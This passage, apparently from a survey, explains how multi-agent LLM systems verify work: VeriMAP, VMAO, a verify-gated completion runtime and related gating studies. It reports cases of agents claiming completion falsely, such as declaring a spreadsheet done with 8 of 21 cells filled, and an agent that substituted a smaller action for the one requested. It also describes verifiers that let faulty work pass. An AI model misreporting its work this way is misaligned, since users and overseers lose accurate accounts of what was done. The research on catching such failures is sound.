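Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP on this problem with MAP-V, a simpler team whose verifier checks each result against the subtask's instruction. In both systems, an executor first solved the equation for a:

a = −(x⁴ + x³ − 2x²) / (x⁴ − 3x² − 4)

The denominator is zero when x is 2 or −2, so both systems proposed these two values. Only 2 is correct. At x = 2, the left side of the original equation equals 16 for every a, so 2 is never a solution. At x = −2, it equals 0 for every a, so −2 is always a solution.

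MAP-V's verifier approved both values because both make the denominator zero. VeriMAP's planner had written a Python check that substitutes each proposed value into the original equation and fails if the result is zero or still depends on *a*. The check rejected −2 with the message that −2 is always a root, and the executor's next answer was 2.

This check succeeded because it used the equation from the request instead of the reasoning in the previous step. But it tests only the values it receives, so an executor that returned an empty list would pass. An earlier version of the paper, *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), gives the planner fuller instructions, including one to cover edge cases such as empty lists. The planner also copied the equation into the check itself, so a wrong sign there would have tested the answer against a different problem.

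### How much the checks helped

Xu and colleagues used five data sets. MultiHopRAG has questions that require several news articles to answer. HumanEval has tasks that involve writing short Python functions, and BigCodeBench-Hard has more complex programming tasks. GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and Olympiads has competition problems. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| System | MultiHopRAG (500 tasks) | HumanEval (164) | BigCodeBench-Hard (74) | GSM8K (500) | Olympiads (500) |
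|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, GPT-4o-mini | 61.20% | 81.10% | 27.03% | 90.00% | 25.00% |
| One agent, GPT-4.1 | 68.40% | 90.24% | 36.49% | 91.80% | 40.80% |
| Team without checks (MAP) | 67.00% | 78.88% | 28.38% | 57.20% | 21.40% |
| Team with a general verifier (MAP-V) | 77.60% | 88.96% | 28.38% | 87.00% | 29.00% |
| VeriMAP without replanning | 75.40% | 91.22% | 31.08% | 89.20% | 32.00% |
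| VeriMAP | 78.20% | 93.92% | 40.54% | 93.60% | 41.20% |

The third row shows how much dividing the work can reduce accuracy. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of the school problems alone, but a team of GPT-4o-mini executors with a stronger planner solved only 57%. VeriMAP solved more than GPT-4o-mini did alone.

Its advantage over a single GPT-4.1 agent is much smaller. It produces three more correct programs out of 74 on BigCodeBench-Hard and solves two more problems out of 500 on Olympiads. A developer who can afford GPT-4.1 for the whole job would see a clear gain only on MultiHopRAG.

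Replanning added about nine percentage points on both BigCodeBench-Hard and Olympiads. For MAP-V, it added nothing on BigCodeBench-Hard and 5.4 points on Olympiads. Replanning starts only after a check fails, so a verifier that approves faulty work also prevents the system from correcting its plan.

The comparison with MAP-V doesn't isolate the effect of the planner's checks. MAP-V builds on the team without checks, which also lacks VeriMAP's fixed input and output formats. Some of the improvement may come from the formats.

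Results were mixed with other planners. VeriMAP still did best on BigCodeBench-Hard and Olympiads when the planner was o3 or Claude Sonnet 4. But on MultiHopRAG with Claude Sonnet 4, it scored 64.6%, against 79.0% for MAP-V and 84.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 alone. A single agent also beat it on HumanEval with both models. *Why Agent Coordination Fails and How VERIMAP Improves Reliability*, a summary from Megagon Labs, where most of the researchers work, says VeriMAP outperforms strong single agents on all the benchmarks, which is true of the main experiment with GPT-4.1 but not of these others.

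The extra cost was on the order of a tenth of a cent per task. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the verifier ran an average of 14 Python checks and two plain-language checks per task. Python checks cost little to run because they don't call a language model.

### Wrong answers that passed every check

Xu and colleagues also counted wrong answers that passed verification and right answers that failed it.

| Data set | Wrong but passed: VeriMAP | Wrong but passed: MAP-V | Right but failed: VeriMAP | Right but failed: MAP-V |
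|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 21.24% | 18.80% | 4.81% | 14.20% |
| HumanEval | 2.14% | 13.51% | 18.57% | 0.68% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 22.97% | 71.62% | 21.62% | 0.00% |
| GSM8K | 6.40% | 12.80% | 0.40% | 1.80% |
| Olympiads | 55.40% | 65.40% | 1.00% | 1.40% |

These appear to be shares of all tasks. MAP-V got 71.62% of the BigCodeBench-Hard programs wrong, and the same share is listed as wrong but passed, so its verifier seems to have approved every faulty program. VeriMAP's checks were far better at catching faulty code, but they also rejected correct programs in more than a fifth of tasks. Each of these rejections leads to another attempt at a program that was already correct.

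On the competition problems, VeriMAP's checks caught very few errors. Between 81% and 94% of the wrong solutions passed every check, depending on whether the counts come from before or after replanning, which the paper doesn't specify. If they come from after replanning, solutions that passed were right about 42% of the time, compared with 41% for all solutions. In that case, knowing that a solution had passed every check would have given a user almost no help in judging whether it was correct.

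One likely reason is that it can be hard to check the answer to a difficult mathematics problem without solving it. The equation was unusual because anyone can check a proposed value by substituting it back in. For many other questions, the planner has to write a check without knowing what a right answer looks like, so the check may test little more than the format. The plain-language checks have another weakness, which is that the model that did the work also applies them.

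### Collecting results until enough are complete

Zhang, Cui and colleagues at Amazon Web Services and the bank HSBC designed VMAO for market research (*Verified Multi-Agent Orchestration*, 2026). A planner divides the user's question into sub-questions, assigns each to a type of agent (such as one for web searches or financial data), and writes criteria for a complete answer. Up to three agents work at once, and some wait for results they depend on.

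A verifier then gives each result a completeness score from 0 to 1 and lists missing points and contradictions. If the results aren't good enough, a replanner schedules retries for some sub-questions, adds new ones, or does both. Earlier results stay available, so retries can build on them. When the loop ends, another model call combines everything into a report with sources.

The paper illustrates the loop with the question "Why did service quality decline and what is the profit impact?"

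| Sub-question | Score after round 1 | Score after round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Service metrics | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Customer feedback | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Profit data | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Comparison with competitors | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Root cause | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| External factors | Not yet asked | 0.80 |
| Correlation analysis | Not yet asked | 0.85 |

After the first round, two of five sub-questions were complete. The replanner retried the other three and added two. After the second round, six of seven were complete, and the system wrote its answer without adequate customer feedback, which seems important for explaining a decline in service quality. The final report has a field where the system can note such gaps, but nothing checks that it does.

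The system stops as soon as any one of five conditions is true:

- at least 80% of the sub-questions are complete;
- at least half are complete and the verifier's confidence is at least 75%;
- the last round improved completeness by less than 5%;
- the work has used a million tokens;
- the system has finished three rounds.

The first two conditions concern the quality of the results, and the other three limit the effort. More than 75% of the test queries ended on one of the effort limits, so the system usually wrote its final answer even though its verifier had not marked enough of the work complete. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to cautious thresholds that favour thoroughness over speed. The difference matters to users, so an orchestrator should record which condition ended each run instead of reporting every run as "done".

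Even the 80% rule would be too weak for most products. It gives every sub-question equal weight, so a plan with ten parts could pass with any two missing.

### Twenty-five market research questions

The researchers tested VMAO on 25 questions from experts in the field. Eight were about a company's performance, seven about its competitors, five about its finances and five about its strategy. One of them, for example, was about what was driving the change in revenue per customer.

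Claude Opus 4.5 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for completeness and for the quality of its sources. Human experts then reviewed the scores and changed fewer than 15% of them, usually by half a point.

| System | Completeness | Source quality | Average tokens | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 3.1 | 2.6 | 100,000 | 165 seconds |
| Fixed sequence of agents | 3.5 | 3.2 | 350,000 | 420 seconds |
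| VMAO | 4.2 | 4.1 | 850,000 | 900 seconds |

Completeness improved most on the strategy questions, from 2.8 to 4.3, and least on the performance questions, from 3.4 to 4.1. Zhang and colleagues suggest that verification helps most when a planner can't predict everything an answer will need. This is plausible, but there were only five strategy questions.

The scoring may also favour VMAO, because Claude Opus 4.5 both graded the answers and served as VMAO's verifier. VMAO therefore revised its work in response to criticism from the same model that later graded it, while the other two systems had no verifier. The researchers acknowledge that the grader belongs to the same family as the agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the overlap with the verifier is the more direct problem. The human review only partly reduces this problem, because the experts started from the model's scores.

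VMAO also used 8.5 times as many tokens as the single agent, and the researchers didn't test a single agent with a similar budget. The fixed sequence followed a predetermined plan without verification or replanning, so the comparison can't show which of VMAO's additions helped. The paper gives no confidence intervals. The grades don't measure accuracy, because these questions have no single correct answer. A well-sourced report that covered every aspect of a question could reach the wrong conclusion and still score well on both scales.

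### What each verifier compares the result with

Both verifiers judge results mainly against something the planner wrote.

| | VeriMAP | VMAO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for each result | The planner's checks for that subtask | The sub-question and the planner's criteria for it |
| Who reads the user's request after the first plan | The planner, if a subtask fails three times | The replanner and the model that writes the report |
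| Check on the finished answer | Only the checks on the final subtask | None |

VeriMAP's paper is not entirely consistent about what the verifier receives for a plain-language check. The main text lists the executor's output and the check. An appendix adds the "original task input", which might mean the user's request or only the input to the subtask. Either way, the verifier is instructed to focus strictly on the planner's requirement. The Python checks can't account for anything in the request that the planner left out.

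Zhang and colleagues write that VMAO's verifier assesses whether the collected results satisfy the query. But according to the simplified prompts in their appendix, the verifier receives one sub-question at a time, with the planner's criteria, the result and any results it depends on. It doesn't receive the user's question. The overall judgement is mostly a count of how many parts are complete.

Both designs narrow the receipt gap. VeriMAP runs specific tests instead of relying on an agent's claim that it has finished. These tests work well on code but poorly on competition mathematics. VMAO uses a stronger model to look for missing evidence, so it has the weaknesses of any LLM judge.

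VeriMAP does more to address the composition gap. Its named variables and fixed formats should prevent the fault in which one agent stored data as lists and another expected dictionaries. They would help with the clinic's calendar only if the planner specified the time zone, since "14:00" is a valid time in any zone. A final subtask could also test the parts together, but only if the planner includes one.

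VMAO's verifier looks for contradictions, and the replanner can order further research to resolve them. But nothing checks the report that combines the results. If there are at least ten results or more than 15,000 characters of text, the system first summarises them by type of agent and then combines the summaries. A finding can disappear at either step after the verifier accepted it.

### If the planner leaves something out

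VeriMAP leaves the coverage gap almost entirely open. If its planner overlooked cancellation by clinic staff, the coordinator would return the result once the other three subtasks had passed. The planner would reread the request only if one of those three kept failing, and its instructions would then be to write a plan that fixes that failure.

The same problem arises if the planner misreads the request. If it took the request to mean that patients, not staff, should be able to cancel, it would write a check for the wrong function. The executor would build that function and pass the check, and stricter checks would only enforce the mistake more reliably.

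VMAO has a better chance of catching the omission because its replanner receives the original question and may add to the plan, but the replanner runs only if a planned part is incomplete. If all three planned parts were complete, completeness would be 100% and the loop would end without replanning. If the email part were incomplete, completeness would be 67%, and the replanner would run with instructions to retry the email and add new items to fill gaps. Those items could include the clinic's missing cancellation function.

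The model that writes VMAO's final report also has the original question. It could mention under gaps that the results don't answer that question, but it can't send the work back.

Zhang and colleagues found that most of the replanner's actions were retries rather than new sub-questions. They infer that failed searches and tools caused more gaps than poor planning did. But the system's rules could produce the same pattern, because the replanner must retry every incomplete item and nothing instructs the verifier to check for missing sub-questions.

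The tests of both systems provide little evidence about the coverage gap in products. VMAO answered questions in writing, while VeriMAP solved mathematics problems, answered questions about news articles and wrote short programs. These tasks have far fewer separate requirements than a booking site, and none has parts that must keep working together after delivery.

### Combining the two

A developer could use both, with VeriMAP's checks testing whether each part is acceptable and VMAO's replanner looking for missing parts. To close the coverage gap, someone would also have to compare the plan with the request, even when every part has passed, and check the finished product against the same request.

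Other systems already do parts of this. In the planning design that *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, describes, a reviewer checks the task list for completeness and relevance before any agent starts work. Finding an omission at this stage wastes the least work. *HTN-Orchestrate* comes closer to combining all the parts. Its software validates a plan's coverage before creating the subtasks, and its orchestrator has instructions to send a proposed answer to a verifier, which repeats the research independently.

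No one has measured how many tokens VeriMAP and VMAO would use together, but the published figures give some idea. Verification and replanning took 21% of the tokens in a typical VMAO query. At the average of 850,000 tokens, that is about 180,000, nearly twice what the single agent used for its whole answer. VeriMAP's Python checks would add little to this. Checking the plan and the product against the request once each should also take few tokens compared with a verifier that examines every sub-question in every round.

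VeriMAP starts again from the first subtask whenever it replans. That is affordable for a mathematics problem, but it would be a serious expense for a product like Rajasekaran's music program, whose first build cost $71. A combined system would do better to make repairs as VMAO does, by keeping the results it has already accepted.

Keeping old results is also risky, because VMAO doesn't verify a result again after marking it complete. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for office work, recommends repairing and rechecking just the defective part when a defect is local. If something changes that other steps rely on, it recommends revising the plan and verifying the affected results again. If the clinic's team added cancellation at the last minute, it would also have to retest the calendar, which might still show cancelled appointments even though it had passed before.

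## A runtime where only a read-only verifier can accept completion

VMAO stops as soon as any one of five conditions is true. In a design that two researchers published in May 2026, a task counts as complete only when eleven conditions all hold, and a single agent, the *admission verifier*, decides whether they do. The verifier can read the work and the records about it but can't change the work. The researchers call this pattern verify-gated completion and have built it into a *runtime*, the software that runs a team of agents and keeps its records.

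### From work to claim to acceptance

A worker carries out a task and submits a *claim*, a structured statement that the result may satisfy the objective. The verifier must accept the claim before the user is told that the task is complete. In Dotta's terms, the worker can make a producer's claim but cannot present it as verification.

The agents record each stage in *packets*, structured records that each have an owner and a version.

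| Packet | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Common ground | The objective, success criteria, accepted facts, assumptions, open questions and current owner |
| Claim | What the worker says is done, a snapshot of the evidence and any unresolved questions |
| Evidence | Supporting references, their quality and what is missing |
| Recovery | What went wrong, who must repair it and what they should do next |

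A worker must write the claim packet before the answer goes out. Nobody may add one afterwards, because then the log would no longer show whether the check came before the answer.

### The eleven conditions

The acceptance rule amounts to multiplying the eleven conditions, as ThinkingBox does with its checks, so one failure is enough to withhold the claim:

Accept(claim) = φ₁ × φ₂ × … × φ₁₁

| | What must be true |
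|---|---|
| φ₁ | The common ground matches the current objective and success criteria |
| φ₂ | A claim packet exists and says the work is done, not partly done or unfixed |
| φ₃ | Verification ran in the mode the task requires |
| φ₄ | The evidence reaches the required minimum |
| φ₅ | It is clear who owns the task and who is accountable for it |
| φ₆ | No outdated context remains |
| φ₇ | No reason for blocking remains unresolved |
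| φ₈ | If a difficult question went to the escalation board, a diagnostic reviewer examined it first |
| φ₉ | Someone has dealt with every serious warning or dismissed it under a stated policy |
| φ₁₀ | No recovery is still under way |
| φ₁₁ | No veto is in force |

The simple rules tested on ThinkingBox accepted an attempt unless something had visibly gone wrong. This gate blocks by default, so missing information counts against a claim of completion. Without evidence, the verifier can't tell a working product from an untested one.

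Unclear ownership blocks completion because someone has to act on a failed check. If two agents each assume the other is responsible for the clinic's mail server, neither will repair it.

Outdated context blocks completion because receipts can become stale. If the clinic adds a requirement after the worker has run its tests, those tests cover an older request. The runtime therefore checks for version mismatches and never mixes old packets with new ones. Agents in *Relic* (2026) adopted a similar rule for code. The owner of a change had to record a passing test run on the current main branch immediately before merging, and any later change to that branch invalidated the result.

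A claim that doesn't pass has one of three outcomes. *Blocked* means the team can still repair the work. *Failed* means the team can't safely continue within the task's present scope. *Skipped* means verification ran and did not release the claim, but the runtime has not yet decided how to proceed. The log shows all three publicly as "withheld".

### One claim, blocked and then accepted

The researchers illustrate the process with a five-event trace. The trace doesn't specify which condition failed, so the last column fills in the details with the clinic's confirmation email.

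| Event | Effect | In the clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| Task created | The runtime records the objective, owner and success criteria | One criterion is that each patient receives a confirmation email |
| Claim packet created | The worker proposes completion, and acceptance is pending | The implementer cites its passing email test |
| Verification: blocked | A required condition is still unresolved | The test used a fake mail sender, so the evidence is too weak |
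| Recovery packet created | Someone becomes responsible for the repair and the next action | The implementer must set up a mail server and send a message to a real mailbox |
| Verification: success | The repaired claim satisfies the gate | The new evidence includes the delivered message |

The gate closes the receipt gap here only because the minimum evidence required was a delivered message. If a passing test had been enough, the verifier would have accepted the first claim.

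In a run reported in *StructAgent* (2026), an agent had to fill 21 spreadsheet cells with the host cities of three conferences from 2013 to 2019. It declared the task done with 8 cells filled. The system treats "DONE" as only a proposal, so an auditor checked the cells and rejected the claim. The auditor accepted completion once all 21 cities were present.

### Why the verifier may not repair the work

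A verifier that notices the missing mail server might be able to configure one in a few seconds. But if it did and then recorded a success, the worker's claim would look correct in the log, and nobody would have checked the verifier's repair.

*LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) imposes the same restriction on a coding team. Its reviewer receives the exact version of the code that the worker submitted and can approve or reject it but not edit it. Because the verifier in the verify-gated runtime cannot edit either, even a one-line correction there requires a recovery packet, an owner and another verification.

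### What the 99.5% counts

The researchers report that 1,791 of 1,800 verification events (99.5%) ended in success. They left out one further event that had no recorded outcome.

| Type of event | Total | Success | Blocked | Failed | No outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 17 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Tests, drills and other non-production work | 1,784 | 1,782 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 1,801 | 1,791 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

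Only 17 events came from production, and 9 of those (53%) were successes. A single burst of reporting produced 1,762 of the 1,801 events, or 97.83%. The overall percentage therefore reflects the mix of events more than the gate. If half the events had come from production and both success rates had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been about 76%.

Seventeen events are too few to estimate a production rate. The log also records only a generic reason for the eight production blocks, which isn't enough to tell whether the verifier stopped faulty work or held up good work.

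Counting events instead of tasks also distorts the success rate. The team completed the task in the five-event trace, but its event success rate is 50% because it produced one block and one success. Tasks that never reach the verifier aren't counted. In a separate tally, the researchers found that 11 of 69 production tasks had at least one verification event. All four tasks logged as completed had gone through verification, as the design requires, but four tasks are too few to show that the gate is hard to bypass. The researchers could not calculate the share of eligible tasks that went through the gate, because their records don't show which tasks were ready for a completion claim.

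Even with better task records, the pass rate would not measure how often users got what they asked for. Each success event is the verifier's own receipt, which records that the eleven conditions held. A gate that approved every claim would score 100%. Measuring how often requests were met would require comparing a sample of accepted products with the original requests. The researchers did not do this, and they warn against reading 99.5% as a completion or reliability rate.

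### An advisory checker with 516 false alarms

The runtime also has a rule-based checker that audits the same conditions but cannot block work. In a test on 2,044 samples, it marked 1,526 as safe to proceed, and none of those was a false success. It marked the other 518 as blocked or risky, but only 2 of these warnings were correct, a precision of 0.39%.

The same test gave an agreement rate of 98.58%, counting only the 1,548 samples with a comparable final outcome. The checker agreed on 1,526 of them. A high rate was also easy to achieve because almost nothing in the test needed blocking. The researchers count only two actual blocked cases, so a checker that approved everything would have made just two mistakes.

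The researchers sensibly kept this checker advisory. If it had controlled completion, it would have stopped about a quarter of the samples, nearly all unnecessarily.

### Gates tested against an outside standard

To measure whether a gate accepts the right work, researchers need a result that the gate didn't produce. In *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark's grader provided one by scoring the agent's work on 108 long computer tasks, such as editing spreadsheets and importing calendars.

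When the agent tried to finish, a separate gate received the user's exact instruction and read-only access to the machine, but not the agent's plan or explanation. If the gate rejected the work, the agent could try again, for up to three rounds. The table gives the final verdicts for the 105 tasks that reached the gate.

| Final verdict | Fully correct | Not fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 28 | 68 |
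| Fail | 1 | 8 |

Of the 96 tasks that passed, 29% were fully correct, compared with 28% of all tasks that reached the gate, so a pass was almost no evidence of correctness. Most of the accepted errors were wrong values or misread instructions. The gate used the same sources as the agent and often interpreted them the same way, so it reached the same wrong answer.

The gate did better when part of the product was missing. In one calendar task, the downloaded file held all 14 events but the calendar itself contained only 8, and the gate detected the gap. The agent fully solved 26.9% of tasks with the gate and 23.1% without it. The difference is about four tasks, so it could be due to chance.

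*Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison with ungated work that the verify-gated runtime lacks. In 31 of 1,800 cases, coding agents in an ordinary loop carried forward faults that visible tests missed but hidden tests caught. This fell to 2 of 1,800 when current evidence had to pass a gate, and to 14 when a reviewer was added but its decision was not binding. Both the extra review and the power to stop the work therefore seem to have mattered. But the rate was only 1.7% even in the ordinary loop, and the experiment used 24 tasks and one family of models.

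### Acceptance tests and early stopping

In ordinary software delivery, an acceptance test runs the finished product against criteria agreed with the customer. The verify-gated runtime also requires work to pass before release, but its verifier examines packets, so it comes close to an acceptance test only if the evidence includes one. The *StateAct* gate is closer in form because it opens the saved file or calendar, and Yang and colleagues make the same comparison.

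Software companies also use merge gates, which control what enters the main version of a program. In *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of coding agents at a financial technology startup, the team's merge tools check one named test result on the latest version of the code instead of a combined status. The study also proposes requiring someone other than the author of the latest change to approve it. It warns that approval counts don't show what a reviewer read. The 1,791 successes don't show this either.

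Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) include "Stopping Too Early" among the 36 types of exception in *SHIELDA*, their framework for handling errors in agent workflows. Their example, from Cemri and colleagues, is a team that produces a design and stops before anyone implements it. They advise developers to define completion by the goals of the whole task and to test the stopping condition against the overall state, not the success of one step. If it is unclear whether the task is complete, the agent should keep it open, check again or escalate.

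The verify-gated runtime closely follows the last part of this advice, since an unclear claim stays withheld and can go to a reviewer and then an escalation board. Whether it tests the whole task depends on the criteria in the common-ground packet. *SHIELDA* also suggests checking that agents used all the expected tools, which is weaker evidence because a tool can run without producing the right result.

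*The Unreliable Progress Bar* offers some support for taking the stopping decision away from the agent. When the model's own completion marker determined when sessions ended, 114 of 336 ended correctly. Another 62 ended because a message lacked the marker, and 8 because the model declared completion too soon. When the runtime controlled stopping, both kinds of error disappeared and 164 sessions ended correctly. More than half still did not end correctly, because the agents had not done the work.

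*SHIELDA*'s only case study concerns a different exception, but it shows how easily an agent can substitute a smaller achievement for the one requested. A user asked the coding agent AutoPR to add a named person as a reviewer of a proposed code change, then state in the project's introduction that a review had been requested. GitHub rejected the agent's first attempt because it altered a protected file. After the repair, the agent created a text file asking the person for a review, mentioned them in the proposal and updated the introduction. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this fulfilled the original goal, but mentioning a person does not assign them as a reviewer. The test account's name began with "nonexistent-user", so the assignment was probably impossible, and an accurate report would have included that.

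### What blocking by default costs

A gate with eleven conditions blocks a good claim if any one of them wrongly fails. If each condition wrongly fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, the gate blocks 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10%, of good claims. At 5% per condition, it blocks 43%. If wrong failures tend to occur together, the gate would block fewer good claims, but the team still has to investigate each block.

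In the *LoopSkill* experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave three systems 30 minutes for each of 20 software repairs. An ordinary coding agent produced a correct repair in 14 of 20 cases, an implementer with an independent reviewer in 11 of 19, and the gated system in 7 of 19. None of the 19 gated runs reached final acceptance, so even the seven correct repairs remained officially unfinished.

*LoopSkill* is stricter than the verify-gated runtime. It requires matching identifiers for the task, code, report and review, and it won't finish until an outside authority confirms that the automation has paused. The researchers cut their planned 140 runs to 60 after seeing interim results, and describe the study as exploratory. The study shows that a gate can block everything while following its rules, but it doesn't predict how much correct work another gate would block.

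The verify-gated runtime's logs don't consistently record time or tokens, so its overhead is unknown. Its designers recommend it for work in which a wrong "done" has serious consequences, with lighter checks for low-risk tasks. A team that adopts it should record which condition caused each block and have a person examine a sample of the blocked claims. Otherwise, the team won't know whether the blocks prevented any mistakes.

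### When the recorded criteria are wrong

The acceptance rule can't catch a requirement missing from the common-ground packet, just as VeriMAP's checks can't catch one missing from the plan. The runtime evaluates φ₁ from the packet, and no condition requires a comparison with the user's original words.

A criterion can also be present but too easy to satisfy. *Bounded Loops* (2026) uses the term *vacuity* for a gate that passes when the thing it should check is absent. It reports 47 such defects in its own catalogue of gates and 14 more in its tests. In one task, an agent had to repair ledger transactions that didn't reconcile. A check that looks only for mismatches would pass an empty ledger. The instructions forbade deleting rows, but the gate also has to check that the rows are still there. Similarly, an empty clinic calendar would satisfy the criterion "no appointment appears at the wrong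 time."

One fix would be to store the user's exact request in the common-ground packet and add a twelfth condition requiring the verifier to compare the success criteria with that request. The verifier could then notice a missing requirement, such as cancellation by staff. The *StateAct* results suggest that this check would be less reliable when both agents misread the same sentence, so an ambiguous requirement should go back to the user before work begins.
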